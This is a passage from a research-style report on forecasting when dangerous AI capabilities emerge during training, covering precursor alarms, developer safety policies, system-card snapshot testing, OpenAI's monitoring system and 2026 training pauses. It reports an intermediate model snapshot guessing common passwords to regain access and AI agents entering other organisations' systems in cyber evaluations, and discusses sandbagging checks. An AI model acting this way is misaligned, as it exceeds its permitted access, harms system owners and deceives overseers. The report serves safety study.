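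Even when some capabilities do jump, most alarms can still be false. If two of the 50 monitored capabilities jump and both set off alarms, a 5% false-alarm rate among the other 48 adds 2.4 false alarms on average.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run at 5%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per capability, which they could hardly establish from blocked runs. Howe's rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs once it combined the circuit and behavioural signals. A rule with a true rate of about 9% would do the same one time in 20, so the result can't rule out rates below that. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures also assume that the blocked runs resemble the real one, and Howe's trap language shows how misleading an easy set can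 be.

### One full-size run

A frontier developer has no repeat seeds or blocked copy of the full-size model, but small replicas can partly make up for the lack of both. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss had similar scores, even after fine-tuning. If this holds more widely, a replica can stand in for the full model, but only for abilities that appear at a loss the replica can reach.

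The compute needed depends on how small the replicas can be. One capability needs 19 ordinary replicas to give a 90% range of dates, plus 59 blocked ones, for a total of 78 runs. If each uses 1% of the full run's compute, together they use 78% of it. At 0.1% each, they use about 8%, but such small models will lack more of the relevant abilities. Howe could do 118 language-model runs because they fitted on one consumer graphics card. There is no known public estimate of the staff a frontier developer would need, and building tests that require outside experts would probably take more time than training the replicas.

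A developer could also copy a checkpoint of the full run and continue training the copy without the data that rewards the ability, much as Dong continued training public Pythia models on altered mixtures. This would give a blocked copy at full scale. But the copy would already have trained on that data before the checkpoint, so it can't show whether the precursor would have formed if the data had been missing from the start. Training the copy from day 50 to day 60 would also occupy as much hardware as the real run does for ten days.

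### After a change in the recipe

Calibration holds only for the settings that produced it, so after a change in learning rate or batch size, the previously measured number of steps between alarm and jump no longer applies. Howe's ratio of 0.843 may still hold, but the developer would need a few new replicas to confirm it.

When the training data change, the developer needs new blocked runs as well as new replicas, because the thresholds may shift and a precursor may become useful for other reasons. Snell and colleagues compared two generations of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training data. Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so they measured both generations' loss on the same held-out web text. Scores on MMLU began to rise at a loss of 2.23 in the first generation and 2.32 in the second. Using the first generation's starting point for the second would have caused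 an error of 0.09 nats, almost the whole margin allowed. When they fitted the formula separately to each generation, it correctly predicted that the second would acquire the ability earlier.

Changes during a run also cause problems. When Meituan extended the context of its 560-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that perplexity temporarily got worse while SWE-bench performance improved. A loss-based alarm could misfire during such a change, and a replica trained only at the shorter context would not reproduce the rise in perplexity. Replicas therefore have to follow the planned schedule, including its changes in data, context length and learning rate.

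### What an alarm triggers

With more false alarms than real ones, a rule that stopped the run at every alarm would soon lose support inside the company. A precursor alarm is better used to start less disruptive steps: denser checkpoints, the fine-tuned tests, and a check that the recipe hasn't changed since calibration. A positive result from the fine-tuned tests is stronger grounds for stopping the run or securing the weights.

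The rule also has to cover the case where the tests aren't finished in time. Howe's tested interval puts the jump between 1.11 and 1.36 times the time of the alarm. In the illustration above, the signal crosses on day 50.6 and the developer notices it by day 52.6. The crossing could have come at any time after the last checkpoint before the alarm, so the developer should count from that checkpoint, which puts the earliest likely jump at about day 56. Testing ends on day 57.6, so a cautious rule would pause the run on day 56 until the results are in, a delay of about a day and a half. If all 2.5 expected false alarms caused a pause that long, the run would lose about four days.

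## What developers check during training today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic tests checkpoints as well as the finished model. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons. But when the companies forecast capabilities, they extrapolate from computing power or from the scores of earlier models, and none of their published forecasts starts from measurements taken during a training run.

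The companies use voluntary safety policies to set out what they will test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of three early policies, found that developers typically planned tests during training and both before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if their safeguards proved insufficient. The policies' rules on when to test have changed a lot since the first versions.

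### Tests at multiples of compute

The first policies tied testing to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. It would fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability before each test, then test it with and without safeguards. Anthropic's rule called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after a fixed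 period of post-training improvements, initially three months.

Another commentary from the time, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, used the induction jump to argue for the shorter interval. It cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that in-context learning emerges fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and concluded that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. Olsson and colleagues saw the jump happen even faster, within a single doubling of compute.

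Testing only when compute has doubled or quadrupled would probably miss a precursor. If the alarm comes at 0.843 of the time to the jump, as in Howe's small models, the chance that a test falls between the alarm and the jump is about one in four with the doubling interval and about one in eight with the fourfold interval. In a 90-day run at constant speed, if one test falls on the last day, the previous test falls on day 45 under the doubling rule and around day 22 under the fourfold rule.

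Anthropic's first policy also required a 6× buffer, a safety margin between current models and a capability threshold. Such a buffer relies on a forecast of how far an ability can improve as training scales up. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict such improvements with confidence, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

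Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024 no longer set a fixed buffer size. It called only for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A theory that predicted capability jumps would make it possible to set the buffer's size, but Anthropic had no such theory in 2024.

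The same review explains why Anthropic stopped testing so often. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic found that the three-month interval pushed its teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. Its experience suggests that developers can't simply repeat thorough tests at every checkpoint.

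### The current policies

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report with the results of its capability tests every three to six months. The policy no longer ties tests to compute, and it doesn't tie them to checkpoints. Each report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers any internally used model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition.

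Between these reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of the kinds above.

These deadlines all apply to models already in use. A model could acquire a dangerous ability on day 60 of a training run without triggering any of them, and a 90-day run could begin and end between two Risk Reports. Anthropic may well test for the ability anyway, but the policy does not require it to at that point.

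One part of the policy does involve a forecast: the threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would mean roughly an 81-fold increase. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic can act before the acceleration has happened. But the forecast is about the pace of progress across generations of models, not about when one model will learn a particular skill.

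Crossing that threshold does not necessarily stop a run. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. It makes a similar promise for when all such competitors have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it may pause but does not commit to doing so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency, though one that still relies largely on what the company says about itself. It raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but prefers the change to commitments that Anthropic would not have kept.

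The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to track and prepare for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Biological and chemical capabilities make up one of its three areas, and cybersecurity is another. OpenAI sorts models by capability, and a model at the highest level, Critical, needs safeguards during development as well as before release. A developer can apply this rule in time only if it notices the capability during the training run. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 without waiting for proof that the model had reached Critical, but it was still assessing an existing model.

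Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are test results that a model should reach before it has a dangerous capability. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), the company draws up a response plan once a model reaches one, and a body such as its AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the plan. The threshold gives advance warning if the capability grows gradually. If it jumps, a model could go from below the alert threshold to above the dangerous level between two tests, and the alert would come only after the model had the capability. Choosing a good alert threshold therefore requires estimating how fast the capability can grow between tests, which Anthropic found it could not predict with confidence.

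### Tests on intermediate checkpoints

Companies report test results in system cards, long documents published with each new model. The cards are the best public evidence of what developers do with checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots.

Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, according to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). It decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold based on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. The card doesn't give the number of snapshots or the time between them, so outsiders can't judge whether a sudden gain would have shown up as a trend or as a single surprising result at the end.

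Several results in the card come from unfinished versions of the model. Anthropic ran its tests of AI research ability on an earlier snapshot, which it judged representative of the final model. This is reasonable if the last part of training changes little, but the tests would miss an ability the model acquired after that snapshot.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on telling the two proteins apart, and the other produced none and gave no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic used this as evidence that Opus 5 is less able to help develop new biological weapons. The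 result is weaker evidence about the released model, because the experiment used an early snapshot and only two attempts.

The snapshots also behaved in ways that nobody had set out to test. After someone accidentally logged an intermediate snapshot out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that occasional actions like this in pursuit of a task do not reflect significant risk.

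Anthropic also used snapshots to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was hiding its abilities, known as sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's account of these tests from February 2026. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness training. Another Claude model graded each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate mistakes, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. The researchers also looked by hand at cases where scores fell a lot between an earlier and a later checkpoint.

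Checking for sandbagging matters for forecasting because a model that learns to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities can score lower while its ability keeps growing. A developer who plotted only the scores would think the capability was declining. A signal computed from the model's internals might not have this weakness, but nobody has tested one against a model that sandbags.

Newer cards follow a similar practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results for the final snapshots by default. Outside evaluators tested versions of the model with and without harmlessness training. METR's test results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model accelerates the company's research only in line with existing trends. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour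 from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, not because of anything it had measured during training.

Some of the alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were built only after training, so they could not have warned anyone during the run. OpenAI clarified when these tests were built in an update six days after publication, which also stated that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

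### Trends across models

To judge whether progress is speeding up, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It fits a straight line to the scores of frontier models over time and compares each new model with that line. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, but the difference is too small to tell them apart because each score has a 95% confidence interval about eight or nine points wide. Both scores are above the line Anthropic fitted to models before Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of its class. Anthropic does not interpret Opus 5's score as a sign of further acceleration, though it calls the evidence inconclusive.

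This is a loose kind of forecast, in that Anthropic would take a departure from the line as a sign of faster progress ahead. But the index has only one point for each finished model. It also averages over dozens of benchmarks, so a jump in one ability would barely change it.

Anthropic used to rely on a more direct test, giving models research tasks that would take a skilled person hours. A model that failed could not yet speed up AI research much. The table shows three of these tasks, with the score that Anthropic equates to 40 hours of human work.

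| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Equivalent of 40 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3 |
| Writing a new compiler (complex tests passed) | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% |

Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks in the suite, so the suite can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic now relies mainly on the experience of staff who work with the model, and they don't think it is close to replacing them. It also tracks how much AI speeds up its research, and saw no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. Staff can judge a model this way only once it works well enough to use. Losing these tests also makes forecasting harder, because a forecast needs a measurable event to predict.

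OpenAI bases its long-range expectations on compute. In an essay on the course of AI progress, it attributes advances in machine intelligence mainly to growing computing power, and describes how consistent returns to scaling across several projects around 2017 led it to seek much more compute. Returns to scaling can be steady on average while individual abilities appear abruptly, as in Snell and colleagues' four tasks. A developer who knows only how much compute the next model will use can expect it to be better, but can't predict which abilities it will gain or on which day of the run.

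### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer.

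OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. In the meantime it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to assess their behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence that they were aligned. It restarted the run on 28 August. This is similar to calibrating on small replicas, but OpenAI wanted to know whether training at the larger scale would be safe. It did not describe any attempt to predict when particular abilities would appear in the larger run.

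In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Under a written rule, these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools.

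Pausing is the default response, and the people on call have to justify continuing. A company can accept this rule here because the pause affects one activity and the teams can usually resolve an alarm quickly. But a precursor alarm in pretraining might take days of testing to resolve. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, whereas a program could measure an attention score on a short text with almost none.

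OpenAI's detectors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model must already be able to attempt these things to trigger them, so the detectors limit the damage from an ability but do not warn that one is coming. The pauses also concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that the solvable models describe least well.

OpenAI paused only part of its work, then resumed some workloads under stronger controls and kept others paused. It described this as acting on its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. It also moved safety work earlier in model development and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could in principle ask to see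 checkpoints and how closely spaced they are, which no system card discloses in full.

### Safety cases before a run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, so that developers would have to explain why a system is safe enough to create as well as to release. Anthropic's policy similarly asks for a strong argument that risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls. OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before a frontier training run.

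It is much harder to argue that a model is safe to train than that it is safe to release. Before release, a developer can argue that the finished model lacks a dangerous ability and support this with tests. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue that the run won't produce the ability, or that the safeguards will be strong enough if it does.

The first argument depends on a forecast, and neither extrapolation from smaller models nor replicas can yet reliably predict an ability that arises only at full scale. The second argument assumes that the ability will arrive, so it requires no forecast, but the developer must have the safeguards in place from the first day of the run. This is safer but more expensive, and a reliable forecast would mainly save money by showing which safeguards could wait.

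Until forecasts improve, a safety case could instead set conditions for continuing a training run. Before the run, the developer would list the checkpoints, the tests due at each one and the results that would stop training. At every checkpoint, the developer would argue again that continuing is safe. This argument is also weakest between tests, because it assumes that nothing dangerous will appear before the next checkpoint. A precursor signal with a known false-alarm rate would give that assumption more support for the abilities whose circuits researchers understand.

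### Legal duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further than the voluntary policies. Signatories with the most capable models commit to running lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during development. They choose and must justify these points, which can be based on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development.

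Under the code, signatories also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They choose the method and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A trend across released models would be enough, so the code doesn't require anyone to study training dynamics, though a developer with a working method based on training dynamics could use it for these estimates.

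OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The risk processes described in the new framework apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally. In some cases they also cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. A mid-run checkpoint therefore appears to fall outside these processes until OpenAI starts using it.

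## Whether dangerous capabilities arise the way in-context learning does

Nearly all forecasts based on a model's internals concern in-context learning or a small artificial task. Developers most want warning of other abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to design weapons, or doing AI research without supervision. The induction jump is a poor guide to these abilities if they grow gradually, or if they depend on something other than a circuit that forms in pretraining. Critics have argued for both possibilities, and their oldest argument is that the scoring method creates many of the apparent jumps.

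### Jumps that scoring creates

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests only mark answers right or wrong. CSET describes their arithmetic example, in which the share of sums that models get exactly right jumps at a certain model size, but the number of correct digits climbs smoothly and can be used to predict the jump. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

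Long tasks show the effect most clearly. If breaking into a network takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and the model succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p²⁰. The table gives the result for this task, a shorter one and a longer one.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
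| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If a model completes each step of a 20-step attack with a reliability of 0.80, it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. A developer who recorded only completed attacks might conclude that the model could hardly do the task, while one who scored each step would see that it succeeded at 80% of them.

The same arithmetic limits how fast such a rise can be. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) assume that the loss per token falls with model size N as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting L independent tokens all correct is

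exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

To apply the formula to a single run, we can replace N with training time. Suppose the attack's loss per step halves whenever training time doubles (α = −1). Raising per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss per step from 0.105 to 0.010, which takes more than three doublings. In a 90-day run that ended at 0.99, the attack's success rate would rise from 12% around day 9 to 82% on day 90. The induction jump that Olsson and colleagues saw took less than one doubling of training time.

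Success on a longer task starts to rise later, but the rise is no sharper when measured in doublings of training. Going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of 22, whatever the number of steps L. A gain that large within one doubling would usually mean that the steps themselves had suddenly become more reliable.

Some changes are abrupt even on a graded scale. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the 2022 paper he led. On one of that paper's tasks, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss bends sharply at a certain model size. In another example, partial-credit measures rise at the same threshold as the all-or-nothing score. Critics had blamed the logarithmic axis for the spike in one result, but the spike remained when Wei replotted the result on a linear scale.

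Those examples compare finished models, but a capability can also jump on a continuous scale within a single training run, as in-context learning did when Olsson and colleagues measured it in nats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that changes in a model's internals and in its behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

The metric objection could even help forecasters, since a smooth measure that rises before the jump would give them early warning. But they would have to choose the measure in advance, and CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth measures only after seeing the jumps. Finding such a measure is harder still for complex tasks. In a trial by the research organisation RAND, groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. CSET thinks a smooth measure of how much a model helps such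 a group might exist, but would not be straightforward to develop.

A smooth curve is also useful as a warning only if it looks different on tasks where no jump follows. As models grow, the probability they assign to correct answers tends to rise on many tasks, including ones they still fail. This rise can also mislead, as in one set of multiple-choice results in Wei's 2022 paper, where the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together and separated only at a little over 10²² training operations. A forecaster would have had to track the gap between them, which was flat until then.

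### Many skills in one ability

An attacker who breaks into a network has to read documentation, write code, recognise a misconfigured server and keep track of a plan. If a model learns these skills suddenly but at different times, its ability to hack may still improve gradually.

Eric Michaud and colleagues formalized this idea in 2023 as the quantization model. In the model, a network learns discrete skills, each all at once, starting with those that most often help predict the training text. Suppose that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is now a positive number. After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This removable loss follows a smooth power law, like those researchers measure as models grow, even though the network learns each skill in a jump.

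With α = 1, learning the first skill removes 61% of the removable loss, learning the tenth removes 0.6%, and learning the hundredth removes 0.006%. A dangerous skill that few texts require would be learned late, with no visible effect on the loss. A comment in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* describes learning in real language models similarly, as hundreds or thousands of plateaus and breakthroughs that average out. The commenter concludes that forecasts of the average loss are of little help in predicting which tasks a model will be able to do.

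Whether an ability improves smoothly during training depends on how it combines the skills it needs. Suppose an ability needs 20 skills, and each arrives at a random moment in a 90-day run. If the test is a large set of tasks that each need one of the skills, the score climbs in a nearly straight line. If the test is a single task that needs all 20, the score stays at zero until the last skill arrives, on average around day 86, and then jumps to 100%. Hacking could follow either pattern, since finding some weakness somewhere on the internet resembles the set of tasks, while completing one particular intrusion resembles the single task.

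The closest measurement within a training run comes from Qin and colleagues, whose model improved rapidly, but not suddenly, at fixing software bugs over one stage of pretraining. Because the benchmark averages over 500 problems, the score would look smooth even if the model had learned to solve each problem abruptly, at different times.

A forecaster could therefore track the skills that make up an ability. If the model already had 19 of the 20 skills, the forecaster would need to predict only the arrival of the last one, which might well resemble the induction jump. This requires a list of the skills, but *Emergent abilities and grokking* suggests that for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable components before a model has solved it.

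### Gains that come after pretraining

Induction forms early in training, which is another reason to doubt that findings about it apply to dangerous capabilities. In Howe's Pythia models, it had formed by step 1,000 of 143,000. Much of an agent's skill comes later, through reinforcement learning, and some comes from software around the model. In the 20-step example, suppose a program detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry is independent of the first try, per-step reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%. A theory of how weights change would not predict this gain, just as it would not predict gains from better prompting.

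Pretraining still matters a great deal for these skills, since the models that Qin and colleagues tested fixed at least half as many bugs before post-training as after it.

Jumps also occur later in pretraining than induction, which forms within the first few tens of billions of tokens in the public models. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 1.9 billion weights. For the first trillion tokens, its scores on two exam benchmarks, the Chinese C-Eval and the English MMLU, stayed around 27 and 26. By 1.2 trillion tokens they had risen to about 36 and 33. The developers had not changed the mixture of training data, and the learning rate had not yet begun to fall. They can't explain the rise, though they suspect that good data and a steady, high learning rate played a part.

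However, it is unclear what the model learned. Random guessing on a four-option exam scores 25%, so the model was barely beating chance until the jump. It may have acquired knowledge or learned only how to answer multiple-choice questions, which was the main difference between Zhao and colleagues' successful and failed runs on MMLU.

### Abrupt gains during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also produces plateaus and jumps. The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which uses puzzles based on a 2010 Flash game where players build factories that sort robots. The solutions use a new programming syntax invented for the paper, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

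When Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions, the model learned nothing, because no attempt ever earned a reward. They then rewarded it for the share of test cases that a program passed. Its scores improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps. Then the success rate climbed abruptly, and the trained model could solve essentially all of the test puzzles. The team reports similar behaviour with other models and kinds of problem.

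The plateau in such a run may include rare successes that are not visible in the average score. Each training step used 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, about half of the steps would include a success, although the average would look like zero. A developer could count these successes in the training log. The earlier rise in passed test cases was also a kind of precursor, but the team produced it deliberately by rewarding passed test cases.

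*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning runs, describes a less artificial case. Accuracy on a mathematics task started near 1.2%, rose about fourfold by step 10, and then rose almost sixfold to 29.7% by step 20. Anyone watching only the initial accuracy would have stopped the run. The account also recommends that, before training, developers have the model attempt each of a sample of problems several times and calculate the share of problems on which all attempts get the same score. The model learns nothing from those problems, because this kind of training relies on differences between attempts. At a success rate of 1.2%, with 16 attempts per problem and problems of equal difficulty, about 18% of problems would have at least one success to learn from. If no problem had any successes, the developer could expect no progress until something else changed.

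Theorists have also begun to solve models of reinforcement learning. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, study a one-layer transformer that receives a starting state and a list of moves and must work out the final state. The model can already carry out any single move, and the weights that let it do so stay fixed. Training changes only its attention, which it uses to find the right move in the prompt at each step. The model earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

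Training provably succeeds on short lists, but on long ones the model takes nearly random steps. Its rare successes are mostly lucky guesses that it learns nothing from, so the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the list. Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the correct answer at every step would avoid this problem.

Real reinforcement learning mixes easy and hard problems, so they gave the model lists of several lengths, each R times as long as the one before. If R is large, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is approximately

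(L_max / η) · d^(C−1)

Here L_max is the longest list, η the learning rate, d the number of possible states, and C a constant that depends on how strongly the model has learned the single moves. If R is a moderate constant, such as 2, the wait is at most about

(L_max / η) · d^(CR/(C+R) − 1)

Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors. With C = 5 and R = 2, doubling d would multiply the last factor by 16 in the first formula and by about 1.35 in the second. Once the model succeeds at a new length 1% of the time, it soon succeeds 99% of the time.

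During the long plateaus, a hidden quantity is again growing, in this case the sharpness of the model's attention. The model already earns nearly full rewards on the shorter lists, but training on them keeps sharpening its attention until the next length becomes learnable. A forecaster could in principle extrapolate this growth, as in the staircase model of pretraining. Huang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on multiplication with numbers of different lengths. Progress was steady when the lengths covered a smooth range. When there were only a few widely spaced lengths, performance on the harder problems stalled for long periods and sometimes then jumped.

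The theory requires a perfectly learned single-move skill, a fixed second layer and attention that starts out uniform. In practice, nobody knows the value of C or how to rank the difficulty of hacking tasks on one scale.

Some sudden gains in reinforcement learning are not new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that formatting changed fastest. Over 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of answers with the required tags rose from 11% to 98%, while accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30% to 41%. In another test, adding a fixed pattern to the original model's internal activity, with no reinforcement learning, raised its score under strict marking from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). Much of this model's gain under strict marking therefore came from better presentation. An earlier plateau in the same work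 came from the schedule that lowered the learning rate, since accuracy began to rise again once the researchers held the rate constant. A forecaster would have to rule out such causes before treating a plateau as a sign of a coming jump.

Developers choose the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so they know what to measure when forecasting its effects. They would still need to watch for abilities that arise as a side effect. Sun and colleagues found that their trained models also did better on harder versions of the tasks and on tasks that combined familiar skills, but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution. This suggests that a jump on one task need not bring unrelated abilities, although the evidence comes from small models and artificial programming problems.

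### Circuits nobody has found

No one has found an equivalent of the previous-token head for hacking, weapons design or deception. Howe ranks this gap as the most basic obstacle. A sceptic could therefore accept everything above about abrupt gains and still conclude that solvable models are useless for anticipating the abilities that matter.

The best reply is that different abilities may share a bottleneck. Baherwani and colleagues argue from their patching tests that learning long-range, sparse attention is a key bottleneck for capabilities in general. The reinforcement learning model above has the same bottleneck, since it can make every move from the start and only has to learn where to attend. An agent working through a network faces a similar problem when it has to find one password or error message in thousands of lines of output. If a shared bottleneck governs the timing of many abilities,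 a law fitted to some of them might apply to others whose circuits are unknown.

This remains a hypothesis, and the tasks behind it are short text completions. It may also be specific to transformers. On one of the artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, a network that combines tokens without attention, learned the correct pattern about ten times better than a transformer did, so a law of attention plateaus might not hold for other architectures. A developer who knows that an attention pattern is about to form also can't tell from that alone which ability it will bring.

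Some alignment researchers are more optimistic. They have argued in online debates since 2022 that when an ability surprises people, it usually turns out that nobody knew what to measure. For example, Nanda and colleagues found a circuit that grows before grokking. *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives another example, in networks that learn to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. Their error and loss drop suddenly, but the weights on the relevant inputs grow more gradually beforehand.

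Researchers can always make this argument in hindsight. After any jump, they can look for a quantity that changed earlier, and with billions of weights to search they are likely to find one. The quantity would be evidence about forecasting if they named it before the jump and also applied it to runs without a jump, as Howe did for induction. More cautious supporters claim only that trends in probabilities can show whether a behaviour is becoming more likely, not when it will appear. It is also unclear which probabilities to track for an ability like concealing skills from testers.

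### What trends across models can show

Public data on recent models give some support to both sides. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If general ability arrived in a few large jumps, the index should have risen less evenly. But the quantization model also predicts steady growth when thousands of small jumps overlap, and the index has only one point per finished model, so it can't show whether learning within a run was gradual or abrupt.

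Cyber ability is closer to what worries developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models scored above its earlier trend on cyber tasks. Extrapolating that trend to newer models would have given forecasts that were too low. But this doesn't show that any model gained its skill suddenly, because each result comes from a finished or nearly finished model, and models from different runs also differ in size, data and post-training.

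The institute's most relevant result compares two checkpoints of the same model on a simulated network attack. The older one completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. If the checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Even a real doubling could come from slow progress, because in a 20-step task it only requires reliability per step to rise from 0.942 to 0.975. Two checkpoints are also too few to show whether the success rate rose gradually or suddenly between them.

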